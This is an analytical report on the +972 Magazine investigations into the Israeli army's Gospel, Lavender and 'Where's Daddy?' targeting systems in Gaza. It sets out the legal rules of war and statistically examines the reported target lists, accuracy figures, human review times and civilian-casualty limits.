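# The +972 Magazine and Local Call reports on Israel's Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" systems

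## The outlets, the three systems and the November 2023 report on the Gospel

The Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? are three software tools that the Israeli army has reportedly used to choose and time air strikes in the Gaza Strip. Most of what the public knows about them comes from two articles by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who relied largely on anonymous intelligence officers. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published on 30 November 2023, covered the Gospel. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) revealed the other two on 3 April 2024. The army has acknowledged using the Gospel but disputes much of Abraham's account of how its officers use such tools.

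Both articles are about the war that began on 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist group that governs Gaza, attacked southern Israel. They killed about 1,200 people, by Israel's count, and took around 240 captives. Israel began bombing Gaza the same day and sent in ground forces in late October. By the end of November, the authorities in Gaza had counted roughly 15,000 Palestinian deaths.

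+972 Magazine is a small nonprofit outlet run by Palestinian and Israeli journalists, and Local Call is its Hebrew-language sister site. Abraham writes for both and co-directed the Oscar-winning documentary *No Other Land*. The outlets are open about having a point of view. In the Global Investigative Journalism Network's profile, *+972 and Local Call*, the magazine's editor-in-chief speaks of its "clear and uncompromising political principles". In the same profile, Abraham says his sources fall into two groups: people who feel they took part in crimes and want Israelis to know, and people who see nothing wrong in what they did and talk freely. The second group has no obvious reason to discredit the army, but the November article does not identify which sources belong to which group.

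Reporting on the army in Israel also has to pass a military censor, who blocked 613 articles outright in 2023, according to GIJN. If a technical detail is missing from Abraham's articles, the sources may not have known it, or the censor may have removed it.

Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, cites posts on the army's website that credit Unit 8200, its signals intelligence unit, with developing the Gospel, which won an innovation award in 2020. In 2021 the unit's commander published a book under his initials. Abraham reports that in it he argued for a machine that could generate thousands of targets in wartime, because human analysts were a "bottleneck".

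According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack, Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and Where's Daddy? notifies operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home. None of the three is an autonomous weapon, because a human separately decides whether to attack.

Targeting buildings overlaps with targeting people, since a private house typically becomes a target because of who supposedly lives in it. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who had worked on targeting for the Israeli government, told Brumfiel that the Gospel's recommendations could include individual fighters. He was speaking months before Lavender became public, and may have meant the whole chain of programs.

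### The rules of war

To be lawful, a strike must first satisfy the rule of distinction, which allows an army to aim attacks only at fighters and military objects, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's summary of the rules (ICRC 2017). Civilians lose their protection from attack only while taking a direct part in the fighting. A building is a military object only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. An apartment block can therefore become a target if, for instance, militants store rockets in it.

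An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one, according to the ICRC's *Civilian person*. The Case Matrix Network, which publishes legal material on international crimes, traces this presumption to Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

Even when the target is military, proportionality forbids a strike whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule sets no fixed ratio. It depends on what the attacker expected beforehand, so a written forecast of civilian deaths is directly relevant evidence, and a high death toll does not by itself prove a violation. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify their targets. The ICRC notes that these basic rules also exist in customary law, both for wars between states and for wars against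 armed groups.

### The article of 30 November 2023

For the November article, Abraham interviewed seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, including military intelligence and air force staff. He also used Palestinian testimony, data from Gaza and official Israeli statements. He does not say how many of the seven served after 7 October, and several of those he quotes at greatest length are explicitly discussing earlier wars.

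He argues that three things helped make the bombing so destructive: wider permission to hit targets that were not distinctly military, looser limits on civilian deaths, and an AI system that supplied more targets. The first two are policy decisions that an army could make without any software. The article describes the Gospel in detail only in its later part.

The sources sort the targets of Israeli aircraft into four kinds:

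- tactical targets, such as armed cells, rocket launchers and weapons stores;
- underground targets, chiefly tunnels, some of which run beneath houses;
- power targets, meaning high-rises and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices;
- family homes, which the army bombs in order to kill one resident whom it suspects of being an operative of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

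Human Rights Watch later used much the same categories to describe the Gospel's output, but in the original article they cover air strikes in general, regardless of how the target was found.

On 11 October, the army's spokesperson said that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days (49 per cent) were power targets. +972 Magazine counts nine in the whole of the 2021 war, all of them high-rises. The army also reported 312 power targets in a single Gaza City neighbourhood, which suggests that the label had come to cover much more than towers, so the two counts may not measure the same thing.

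Three people who had planned or carried out strikes on power targets in earlier wars told Abraham that the aim was to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. One described looking for high-rises in which half a floor could be linked to Hamas, and regarded that floor as an excuse. According to +972 Magazine, after the army bombed four multi-storey buildings in the last days of the 2014 war, the security establishment said it wanted to show Gaza's Palestinians that "nothing is immune anymore" and to press Hamas into a ceasefire. Amnesty International concluded that the destruction had no military justification. In the current war, however, the air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, maintained that every attack had a legitimate military target, while conceding that the army had hit whole neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner".

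These positions differ less on the facts than on what the facts justify. If militants use part of a tower, the tower may become a military objective, and the sources agree that the army always found a link of this kind. But the military value of the part they use would then have to justify destroying the whole building and the expected harm to civilians. Pressure on the population cannot count towards that justification, and Human Rights Watch points out that the law of war does not recognise power targets as a category.

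In earlier wars, the sources said, the army emptied these buildings before bombing them. It telephoned residents, fired warning missiles and checked by drone that people were leaving, which took two or three hours, and planners assumed that no civilians would die. Abraham found evidence that this had changed. On 25 October bombs brought down the 12-storey Al-Taj building in Gaza City without warning, burying about 120 people, according to residents. Abraham assumes, but could not establish, that towers like this one were power targets. Tishler confirmed on the record that the army no longer fired small warning strikes at roofs "where there is an enemy". The army's spokesperson told Abraham that it attacked only military targets, warned civilians when circumstances allowed, and faced an enemy that used them as human shields. Some of Abraham's own sources also said that Hamas deliberately endangered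 civilians.

Five sources confirmed that intelligence staff know in advance how many civilians an attack on a private home may kill, and that the figure appears in the target file under "collateral damage". One source explained that when the general order is "Collateral Damage 5", officers may strike every target whose file predicts five civilian deaths or fewer. A fixed limit is quick to apply, but it does not by itself weigh civilian deaths against the target's military importance, as proportionality requires. Five deaths might be acceptable in a strike on a senior commander's home but excessive in a strike on the home of someone of no military importance.

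An official who took part in earlier operations said that in his time a strike on a home with that marking was approved only sometimes, and only if a senior commander lived there. Speaking as an informed outsider to the current war, he added that "to my understanding" the army could now mark the home of any Hamas military operative. Another source said that the number of civilian deaths the army would accept in killing a senior figure had risen from dozens to hundreds, and the article reports one case in which commanders knowingly approved a strike on that scale.

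United Nations figures are consistent with a campaign against homes. At least 312 families had lost ten or more members by 11 November, compared with 20 in the 2014 war. The figures cannot show how the army chose the houses, and the two outlets had no data on how many operatives died in such strikes.

### How the Gospel reportedly works

The army had announced its use of the Gospel on 2 November, four weeks before the article appeared. According to the statement, which Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"* quotes at length, the system rapidly extracts fresh intelligence and makes a recommendation to a human researcher, with the goal of "a complete match" between the recommendation and the researcher's own identification of the target. Brumfiel, drawing on the same announcement, writes that the analyst then decides whether to pass the target on, and that the army's target directorate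 can send it to the air force, the navy or ground commanders, who receive it through a phone app.

A complete match between the system's recommendation and the analyst's conclusion is a much stronger check if the analyst identified the same building independently from the raw intelligence than if the analyst saw the recommendation first and found no reason to reject it. Abraham's sources describe something closer to the second case. A member of the target directorate said that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to examine a target deeply, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

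The phrase "mass assassination factory" comes from one former intelligence officer, who said that the emphasis was on quantity rather than quality. The same officer said that a person looks over the targets before each attack, if only briefly. The harshest source and the army therefore agree that humans review the targets, but they disagree about the value of that review.

Less is known about how the technology works. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, lists drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and data on people's movements among the directorate's inputs. The outputs reportedly include an estimate of civilian casualties. According to Abraham's sources, the Gospel also recommends the homes of suspected operatives as targets. Senior Hamas figures go into the tunnels when a war starts, so most of the homes left to find belong to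 relatively junior men.

The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group friendly to the Israeli military, studied the Gospel's trial in the 2021 war. It found, Brumfiel reports, that the army had kept no record of the possible targets its analysts had rejected, so the system had many examples of targets and few of things that only looked like targets. A program trained this way has little basis for telling a command post from an ordinary office with similar traffic. The institute's Blaise Misztal hoped the army had since fixed the problem.

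### Target rates

+972 Magazine gives totals for the current war and four earlier campaigns, from which the daily rates follow by division.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The last total, over 15,000 targets, is the official figure from the IDF's *Operational Update* (2023). By that count, the army was striking targets about three times as fast as in 2021. It averaged 537 a day over the first five days and about 410 a day after that.

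A claim from Aviv Kochavi, the army's former chief of staff, is a weak explanation for the jump. In a June 2023 interview, he said that the "machine" activated in the 2021 war generated 100 new targets every day, whereas the army had at times created 50 in a year. Taken literally, that is a 730-fold increase. But 50 a year sounds like a low point, and it cannot describe all of the army's target-finding, since the army struck more than 5,000 targets in 2014. Kochavi also seems to have used "machine" to mean the target directorate, including its hundreds of soldiers as well as its software.

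The figure of 100 targets a day also seems inconsistent with other accounts of the same war. That rate would give 1,100 targets over 11 days, but Brumfiel cites press reports that the Gospel identified about 200, or some 18 a day. Business Insider reports Kochavi's claim as up to 100 targets in a single day, half of which the army would attack. The accounts are easier to reconcile if 100 was a peak.

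In the current war, the army produced targets much more slowly than it struck them. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, an admiring report on military intelligence from early November, says that the directorate produced about 150 targets a day and entered the war with several thousand in stock. The Times of Israel reported a similar pace, citing the army's figure of some 1,200 new targets in roughly the first week of the ground offensive. At 150 a day, the directorate would have added about 4,000 targets in four weeks, during which the army struck 12,000. The other 8,000 must have come from the existing stock or from elsewhere, unless the published figures count different things. These figures therefore fall far short of supporting a headline such as The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza*.

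Abraham argues more cautiously for the Gospel's importance. His sources recalled that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets of military value after a few weeks or less, at 100 to 200 strikes a day. In 2023 it had not run out after nearly two months of much heavier bombing, and he suggests that the explanation "may lie" in the Gospel. Looser targeting rules would also have increased the number of targets. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, so the number of potential targets is enormous if any member's home qualifies. Someone would still have to find the addresses, and software reduces that work.

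The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, a critic of military AI, reads the article as saying that the permissive bombing policy created a need for an unbroken stream of targets, which the Gospel helped to meet. That seems the most natural reading, but one cannot tell from the public figures how much the software added. To work that out, one would need to know how many of the buildings struck began as Gospel recommendations, and how many of them analysts would have found without the software. In December 2023 Brumfiel could not establish even the first number.

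## How Lavender is said to mark people, and what its numbers mean

Before October 2023, the Israeli army used the term "human target" for a senior militant whom it was prepared to kill at home, even with civilians around him. Officers first had to gather evidence that the man held a senior military role, find his address and phone number, and establish when he was home. They called this incrimination. A legal adviser signed off each name, according to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which drew on the same six intelligence officers as the +972 article and on others familiar with the earlier wars. The work was manageable because the list held only a few dozen people.

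After 7 October, according to +972 Magazine, the army made every member of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad a human target, whatever his rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, and the army did not know who many of them were. A senior officer whom the article calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The army reportedly used Lavender to identify them. All six officers interviewed for the article served during the war and had used such tools, but much of the detail comes from B. alone, including some of the most quoted numbers.

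### From known militants to a score

The software starts from people the army already regards as militants. It picks out characteristics they share, known as features, and looks for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be active in one of the two military wings. Someone with several incriminating features gets a high score.

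Human Rights Watch thinks that Lavender probably uses "positive unlabeled learning", a method for training an algorithm with confirmed examples of only one kind. It infers this from an Israeli officer's presentation about either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The army has a list of known militants but presumably no list of confirmed civilians. Everyone else is unlabelled, and this group includes both civilians and unknown militants. The algorithm learns what distinguishes the known militants from the unlabelled group, then ranks people in that group by how closely they resemble the known militants. This works well only if the known militants are typical of the unknown ones. If Israel mostly tracked senior men before the war, as B.'s remark suggests, its examples may have been a poor guide to identifying junior ones.

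The features Lavender actually uses to score people are secret. The closest thing to a public list is in *The Human-Machine Team* (2021), a book by Unit 8200's commander, Brigadier General Y.S. Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation* (2024) names him as Yossi Sariel. According to +972 Magazine, his examples of features that could raise a person's score include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently. People choose the features at first, and the machine finds others over time.

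In this war, changing phones and addresses would be weak evidence that someone was a militant. On 13 October the army ordered the more than one million people in northern Gaza to leave, and one of the sources said that in war Palestinians change phones "all the time". Features that separated militants from civilians fairly well in peacetime may therefore have worked much less well by late October. It is unclear whether Lavender used these features, or whether the army adjusted for the upheaval.

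The book also matches Lavender less closely than the +972 article suggests. The passage the article quotes about a human "bottleneck" concerns tens of thousands of rocket launchers that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, has hidden among civilian buildings. Sariel imagines having 80,000 targets before a war and 1,500 new ones every day, and always knowing whether fighters are manning each launcher, so that the army can strike with the least possible harm to civilians. A rocket launcher is a military object regardless of who is near it, but it is much harder to infer from a man's contacts and movements whether he belongs to an armed group.

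Sariel wanted people and machines to work like partners in Talmud study. He retells the story of a rabbi who despairs because his new study partner gives him 24 reasons why he is right, while his old partner used to give him 24 reasons why he was wrong. According to the sources, the officers who used Lavender were much more inclined to agree with the machine than to challenge it.

### The threshold and the approval

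Officers choose the threshold score at which Lavender marks a person. The article doesn't give that score, and a score of 80 need not mean an 80 per cent chance of being a militant. Lowering the threshold adds people whom the software ranks as less likely to be militants than those already on the list. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted for more. If so, the evidence needed to mark a man depended partly on how many targets the army wanted that day. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that a person of doubtful status counts as a civilian.

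B. seems to conflate two reasons why the size of the list kept changing. He mentions the threshold, but he also says that the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that the machine then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. Lowering the threshold adds people whom the software rates as less likely to be operatives, while broadening the definition changes who counts as a correct identification. The list can therefore fill up with civilians without its measured accuracy falling.

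In the first two weeks or so of the war, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked, and concluded that about 90 per cent had been marked correctly. According to The Guardian, Unit 8200 had refined the algorithm and adjusted its search parameters before reaching this figure. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. From that point, the sources said, officers were to treat a mark almost as an order. They did not have to find out why the software had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence.

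For suspected junior operatives, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was a man, because officers assumed that neither military wing has women in its ranks. B. said that telling a male voice from a female one does not take long, which suggests that he was listening to intercepted calls. With this check, officers would notice if an operative had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother.

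The IDF rejects this account and says that its analysts must independently verify that every target is lawful. Abraham himself described the practice somewhat more narrowly in a New Yorker interview, *Inside Israel’s Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024). He said that the male-only protocol applied "in certain areas" of the army, and that some lower-ranking officers found it so outrageous that they checked more than it required. The protocol is therefore best read as a minimum that some units worked to, and it may not describe every strike.

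The sources also disagree about how long the army bombed junior operatives on this scale. An officer called E. said that it did so only for the first week or two, and stopped mainly to save bombs. Taken literally, his account means that the bombing stopped at about the time the army approved the lists. Another source said that a few weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza, the army began to pursue everyone Lavender had marked. Abraham told The New Yorker that the practice was most prevalent in the first two months. E. may have known only part of the operation, but the difference affects how many people the army could have killed based on Lavender's lists.

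### Who gets marked by mistake

Some of the errors the sources describe come from attaching data to the wrong person. A resident may share a name and nickname with an operative, or use a phone that once belonged to one. In other cases the data belongs to the right person, but he is not a militant and only communicates in similar ways. The sources said this can happen with police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives.

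B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones changing hands. An operative would give his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the army would bomb that man at home with his family. A better scoring algorithm would not have solved this, because the phone's history really was that of a militant. Someone had to check who had the phone at the time. The problem probably got worse as the war went on and more people lost, lent or replaced their phones.

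The training data was another source of error. A person who had worked with the data science team said it included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, some of them civil defence workers, whom he did not regard as militants. He also worried that if the software learned to treat a civil defence worker's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy, it would give higher scores to other civilians with similar patterns.

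To correct such errors, the army would have had to feed its mistakes back into the software. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while using it. This is weak evidence that no process existed, since the army would have little reason to publicise one. But if officers rarely checked the evidence behind a mark, they would seldom have discovered that it was wrong.

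### The 37,000

Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. B. called this the peak, and The Guardian says that the list reached that length "at one stage". 37,000 people is about 1.6 per cent of Gaza's population.

The figure is the number of people marked, not the number struck. The army had hit only about 15,000 targets of every kind by 10 November, so it is very unlikely to have bombed most of these people by then. B. spoke of killing "thousands". Another officer, C., said that whenever a strike fell through there were "another 36,000 waiting". If the army struck, say, 5,000 of the marked people and the errors were spread evenly, about 500 of them would have been the wrong men, not counting the neighbours and relatives who died in the strikes.

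According to The Guardian, American and Israeli estimates before the war put the military wing of Hamas at 25,000 to 30,000 people. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list were correctly marked, the list included 33,300 militants, more than that entire force. Members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad could make up the difference, or the estimates may have been too low. Otherwise, the list at its peak was less accurate than the sample suggested, or people outside the military wing were counted as correct. If the list had included all 30,000 Hamas fighters but no members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, 81 per cent of its 37,000 names would have been correct.

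### The 90 per cent

As the sources describe it, the 90 per cent figure is precision, meaning the share of marked people whom the checkers judged correctly marked. It does not measure how many militants the software missed.

"90 per cent accurate" cannot mean that the software judges nine out of ten people correctly. Suppose that a test correctly flags 90 per cent of militants and correctly clears 90 per cent of everyone else, and that 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people are militants. The test would flag 27,000 militants, but also 227,000 other people. Only 11 per cent of those it flagged would be militants, and the list would be almost seven times as long as the reported list of 37,000. Testing only adult men, assumed to number 600,000, would raise the share of militants to only 32 per cent. For the reported list to be 90 per cent right, the software would have to mark only about one in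 600 of Gaza's non-militants.

Even as a measure of precision, the figure leaves a wide range of possible errors. The table applies several assumptions to the peak list. The sample size of 300 is an assumption, because the sources said only that the sample contained "several hundred" people. The 60 per cent and the "one in ten" are also assumptions.

| Assumption | Share correctly marked | People wrongly marked |
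|---|---|---|
| The 90 per cent holds for the whole list | 90% | 3,700 |
| The same, with a 95 per cent margin of error for a sample of 300 | 86.6% to 93.4% | about 2,400 to 5,000 |
| 27,000 people are 90 per cent right, and a lower threshold adds 10,000 who are 60 per cent right | 82% | 6,700 |
| 90 per cent are affiliated with Hamas, but one in ten of those is outside its military wing | 81% | about 7,000 |

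Sampling error is probably not the biggest problem. A larger sample would reduce it, but would not show how accurate the list was if the army drew the sample at one threshold and then used another. None of the sources said which threshold the army used for the sample, or whether anyone repeated the check when the list was at its longest.

The last row of the table reflects a shift in the article's wording. The article first says the sample tested people's "affiliation with Hamas", but later treats the remaining 10 per cent as people who were not in the military wing. As Gaza's government, Hamas also employs police officers and civil servants. If the checkers defined an operative as loosely as whoever prepared the training data did, they would have counted a police officer as correctly marked.

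The check measured how often analysts agreed with Lavender, and analysts can be wrong too. They were presumably working from much the same surveillance as the software, about junior men whom Israel had not routinely tracked. A check of affiliation might also miss the error that B. called the most common. If an operative has given his phone to his son, the name on the list is correct, but the bomb falls on the son.

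For these reasons, 3,700 is better understood as what the army's own figure implies than as an upper limit. Abraham told The New Yorker that, according to his sources, the military knew thousands of civilians were on the list. That claim fits the calculation, but it may be the same 10 per cent expressed as a number of people, and so not new evidence.

### The 20 seconds

The figure of 20 seconds comes from B.'s description of his own practice. He said that he spent about that long on each target at this stage, did "dozens of them every day", and added nothing of value except a stamp of approval. An examination of the expected harm to civilians still followed before a strike, but this stage was the only one in his account at which a person checked whether the army had the right man.

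At 20 seconds each, checking all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. Ten officers working eight hours a day could do it in under three days. If B. checked 60 names a day, he spent 20 minutes a day on them. These checks took so little of the analysts' time that the army could have made them longer. An hour per name would have taken 37,000 hours, or 37 days for a hundred analysts working ten hours a day. An hour would have been enough to look at why the software had marked a man, though perhaps not to establish that he was a militant.

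### The sources' defence of the method

Some of the officers defended what they had done. One said that it was worth an intelligence officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, and that in war one had to accept the software's margin of error, including civilian deaths. Another called the junior men "garbage targets" because they mattered little to the fighting, and was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill one. He still thought such bombings were more ethical than toppling evacuated high-rises for deterrence.

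B. thought that the method had "proven itself". Everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument has some force, because human analysts also make mistakes, and none of the sources gave an error rate for the old procedure. If angry and exhausted analysts would have been right about only 80 per cent of the same 37,000 people, then using the software kept thousands of civilians from being marked.

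But without the software, the army could not have produced a list of that length so quickly. Even if the old procedure had been right only 80 per cent of the time, a list of 50 senior men would have contained 10 mistakes. B. compares Lavender with people doing the same job badly, whereas the policy's critics compare it with not attacking junior operatives' homes. The army says it follows a third option, in which software suggests names and an analyst investigates each one.

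Another officer who used Lavender said that, even without knowing whether the machine was right about a particular person, "you know that statistically it's fine". That applies an average equally to everyone on the list. A man with a score near the top was presumably much more likely to be a militant than one who had just cleared a lowered threshold, but an officer who checked only for a male voice would have approved both.

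## How marked people were reportedly found and bombed at home

After an officer approved a name from Lavender's list, the army still had to find the man, choose a bomb and decide how many other people it was prepared to kill along with him. The six officers who spoke to Abraham describe these steps, but some details come from only one officer. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a much larger investigation published by The New York Times in December 2024, covers most of the same material. It draws on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. The reporters checked the orders they cite with officers who knew their contents.

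### Finding a man at home

A., who served in a target operations room, said that the army bombed suspected militants at home "as a first option" because it was easier. The surveillance systems could automatically link everyone in Gaza to a house. Sixteen of Kingsley's interviewees said that Israel had long kept databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, including one code-named Lavender. Six officers said that some of the data was out of date.

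The officers accepted that Hamas operates among civilians, but several stressed that there was no military activity in the family homes they bombed. That alone does not make a strike unlawful. The IDF regards any member of Hamas's military wing as a lawful target, and A. agreed that killing one was "clearly permitted". The legal difficulty is the harm to relatives and neighbours.

"Where's Daddy?" was one of several programs that alerted the army when a marked man came home. Officers entered names, and the software tracked thousands of people at once. Its alerts went to a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. One source said officers pasted in hundreds of names from the lists and waited to see whom they could kill, and called this "broad hunting." Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function but could not confirm any other technical details.

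Kingsley describes a similar method with a further check, but does not name the software. A system compared a phone's location with its owner's home address. When the two roughly matched, it recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to decide whether they had found a militant. Some officers accepted a man as a militant only if they heard him talk about his role in the military wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed by Lavender was enough, which matches what Abraham's sources said. The army denies that this was its policy.

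In the first two weeks, the officers entered "several thousand" people into the tracking programs. These included Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. When the army later targeted everyone Lavender had marked, some were minors, according to one source.

Another source said that relatively low-ranking officers could decide whom to add. He said he once added about 1,200 people "totally of my own accord", because the number of attacks had fallen and there was a shortage of targets. That is about 3 per cent of the list at its peak. He mentions no new evidence against any of them, though a strike on any of them would still have needed an alert and an estimate of civilian deaths. No other source confirms the episode, but it fits B.'s account of the pressure for more targets.

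Human Rights Watch argues that phone location alone is too weak a basis for a strike. Phones change hands, and the usual ways of locating one, from the cell towers it can reach or from its GPS data, are not accurate enough on their own to direct an attack. The army sometimes had much better information. Three officers told Kingsley that colleagues hacked targets' phones to listen to the people around them, and in some cases could tell how many floors a man had climbed. But seven soldiers and officials said there was often no time for this, especially with low-ranking militants early in the war. Lavender was supposed to find those militants, so the criticism applies most strongly to its targets.

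### The choice of bomb

Three of Abraham's sources said that the army killed junior operatives only with unguided or "dumb" bombs, to save the more expensive guided ones. One said that the army would therefore not attack a junior operative who lived in a high-rise, where killing him would have required a costly "floor bomb" with a more limited effect, but that if his building had only a few floors, the army could bring it down on everyone inside.

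The IDF answers that the "clear majority" of its munitions are guided, that other advanced armies also use unguided bombs, and that its aircraft calculate the release point precisely. +972 Magazine cites an American intelligence estimate, reported by CNN in December 2023, that about 45 per cent of the munitions were unguided. The army could have used guided bombs in most strikes and still kept the unguided ones for junior operatives, so all of these claims can be true. Two officers told Kingsley that by November the air force was running low on the kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones.

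The size of a bomb may also matter more to a family than whether it is guided. Bombs of 1,000 and 2,000 pounds made up 90 per cent of the munitions Israel dropped in the first two weeks. Kingsley compares two attacks on Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In 2014 the army telephoned two neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on his house, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning before dropping a guided one-ton bomb on his siblings' home. The bomb appears to have hit its target, and the explosion flattened five apartments and killed him, 20 of his relatives and at least one neighbour.

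### The number of civilians an officer could risk

Two of Abraham's sources gave different limits on how many civilians officers could kill in a strike on a junior operative. One said up to 20, and the other said up to 15. The first figure matches A.'s account, and the second matches B.'s. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, although "you didn't really count people" then. It later fell to five, which made it hard to attack a man whose whole family was home, and then rose again.

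Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October the military leadership issued an order giving mid-ranking officers the authority to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was one of the lowest-ranking fighters. Israeli protocols have four levels of risk, which allow no civilian deaths, up to five, up to 10 or up to 20. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers often had to conclude that no civilian would be hurt. Sometimes they could risk five deaths, and only rarely 10 or more.

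The limits of five and 20 that Abraham's sources mention match two of these levels, but 15 matches none. B. may have misremembered, or his unit may have worked to its own limit. Kingsley also does not report a drop to five in October. The first tightening he describes came on 5 November, when officers began to need special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat. This makes E.'s claim that the army stopped bombing junior operatives after a week or two less likely, because the army would probably not have needed a new rule for strikes it no longer carried out.

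Suppose that the army expects 12 civilians to die if it bombs a junior operative's house. The answer depends on which limit is in force:

| Limit | When it reportedly applied | Source | Strike expected to kill 12 civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | From 7 October | Kingsley | Allowed |
| 20 | Most of A.'s service | A. | Allowed |
| 15 | First week | B. | Allowed |
| 5 | After the first week, for an unstated time | B. | Barred |
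| 10 | From 5 November | Kingsley | Needs special permission |

Every row has the same man and the same neighbours. Judging proportionality case by case would also mean considering what killing this particular man achieves.

The IDF says it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm individually for each target. This could be consistent with the order of 7 October if 20 was only the most that a mid-ranking officer could approve, and he still had to judge whether a strike below that limit was proportionate. American forces have used limits this way. A general in the war against Islamic State said he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, and that the limit for low-level commanders was typically zero. But Abraham's sources say officers applied the limit to all suspected junior militants without weighing each case. The order is good evidence that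 the limit existed, but it doesn't show whether officers also judged each strike below it.

A second order, from the night of 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day. Military officials called it a precaution to limit the number of strikes, while Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, warned that officers might take it for a quota. Twenty-five strikes that each endangered the maximum of 20 civilians would have reached the daily limit, and the army was hitting more than 500 targets a day. If officers kept to the limit, they must have expected few or no civilian deaths in most of those strikes. The leadership removed the limit two days after issuing the order.

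The army allowed many more civilian deaths when the target was a senior commander. B. said that when it bombed a battalion commander in Gaza City on 2 December, "we knew that we would kill over 100 civilians". Another source said that the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, on 17 October, without knowing exactly where he was. A resident recalled rescuers pulling out around 50 bodies on the first day and more over the following days, so the authorised number can't be taken as the death toll. Four officers told Kingsley that the army occasionally permitted strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians, if senior generals or political leaders approved. *IDF Vets* (2026), from the progressive American news site Common Dreams, reports newer accounts by Israeli veterans, one of whom also refers to authorising the potential killing of 300 civilians.

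The army acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said it had always followed the law. It cited the scale of the Hamas attack, the militants' efforts to hide among civilians and the tunnels. A senior officer said anonymously that the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat. In April 2024 the army had told The Guardian that its legal policy "did not change during the course of the war", but that statement concerned who counts as a lawful target. The two statements do not contradict each other, and the later one, to the Times, makes it hard to dismiss the officers' basic claim that the rules became looser.

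### Estimating who was inside

Officers had only an estimate of how many civilians were in the house to compare with the limit. Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars, analysts spent a lot of time verifying who was there. In this war, software took the number of people who had lived in the house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half had left, a house with 10 residents counted as holding five. One source said the results were not always whole numbers. The same source said the army once bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

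Seventeen soldiers and officials described essentially the same model to The New York Times, in which the army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and estimated how many people remained in each by comparing phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found some evidence that does not depend on anonymous officers. The source code of the army's evacuation website contained data for 620 blocks, including population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. The data appeared to be partly for projecting civilian harm, though the organisation could not definitively confirm its origin or use.

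The model could fail badly because people who flee one house often crowd into another. Before the war, 16 members of the Malaka family lived in a three-storey building on the edge of Gaza City. By 16 November 2023, it held 52 people, according to two survivors. If a fifth of the neighbourhood's residents had stayed, the model would have predicted about three people in the building, few enough to pass even a limit of five. The army hit the house and killed at least 42 people, by the survivors' count. It said it was aiming at a tunnel. Phone reception had failed across Gaza several hours earlier, so a search for the residents' phones might have made the building look empty.

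Even if errors like this averaged out across Gaza, the model would tend to underestimate the deaths in the strikes that officers approved. When an estimate was too high, the limit might stop a strike that it should have allowed, but strikes with estimates that were too low went ahead and killed more people than predicted.

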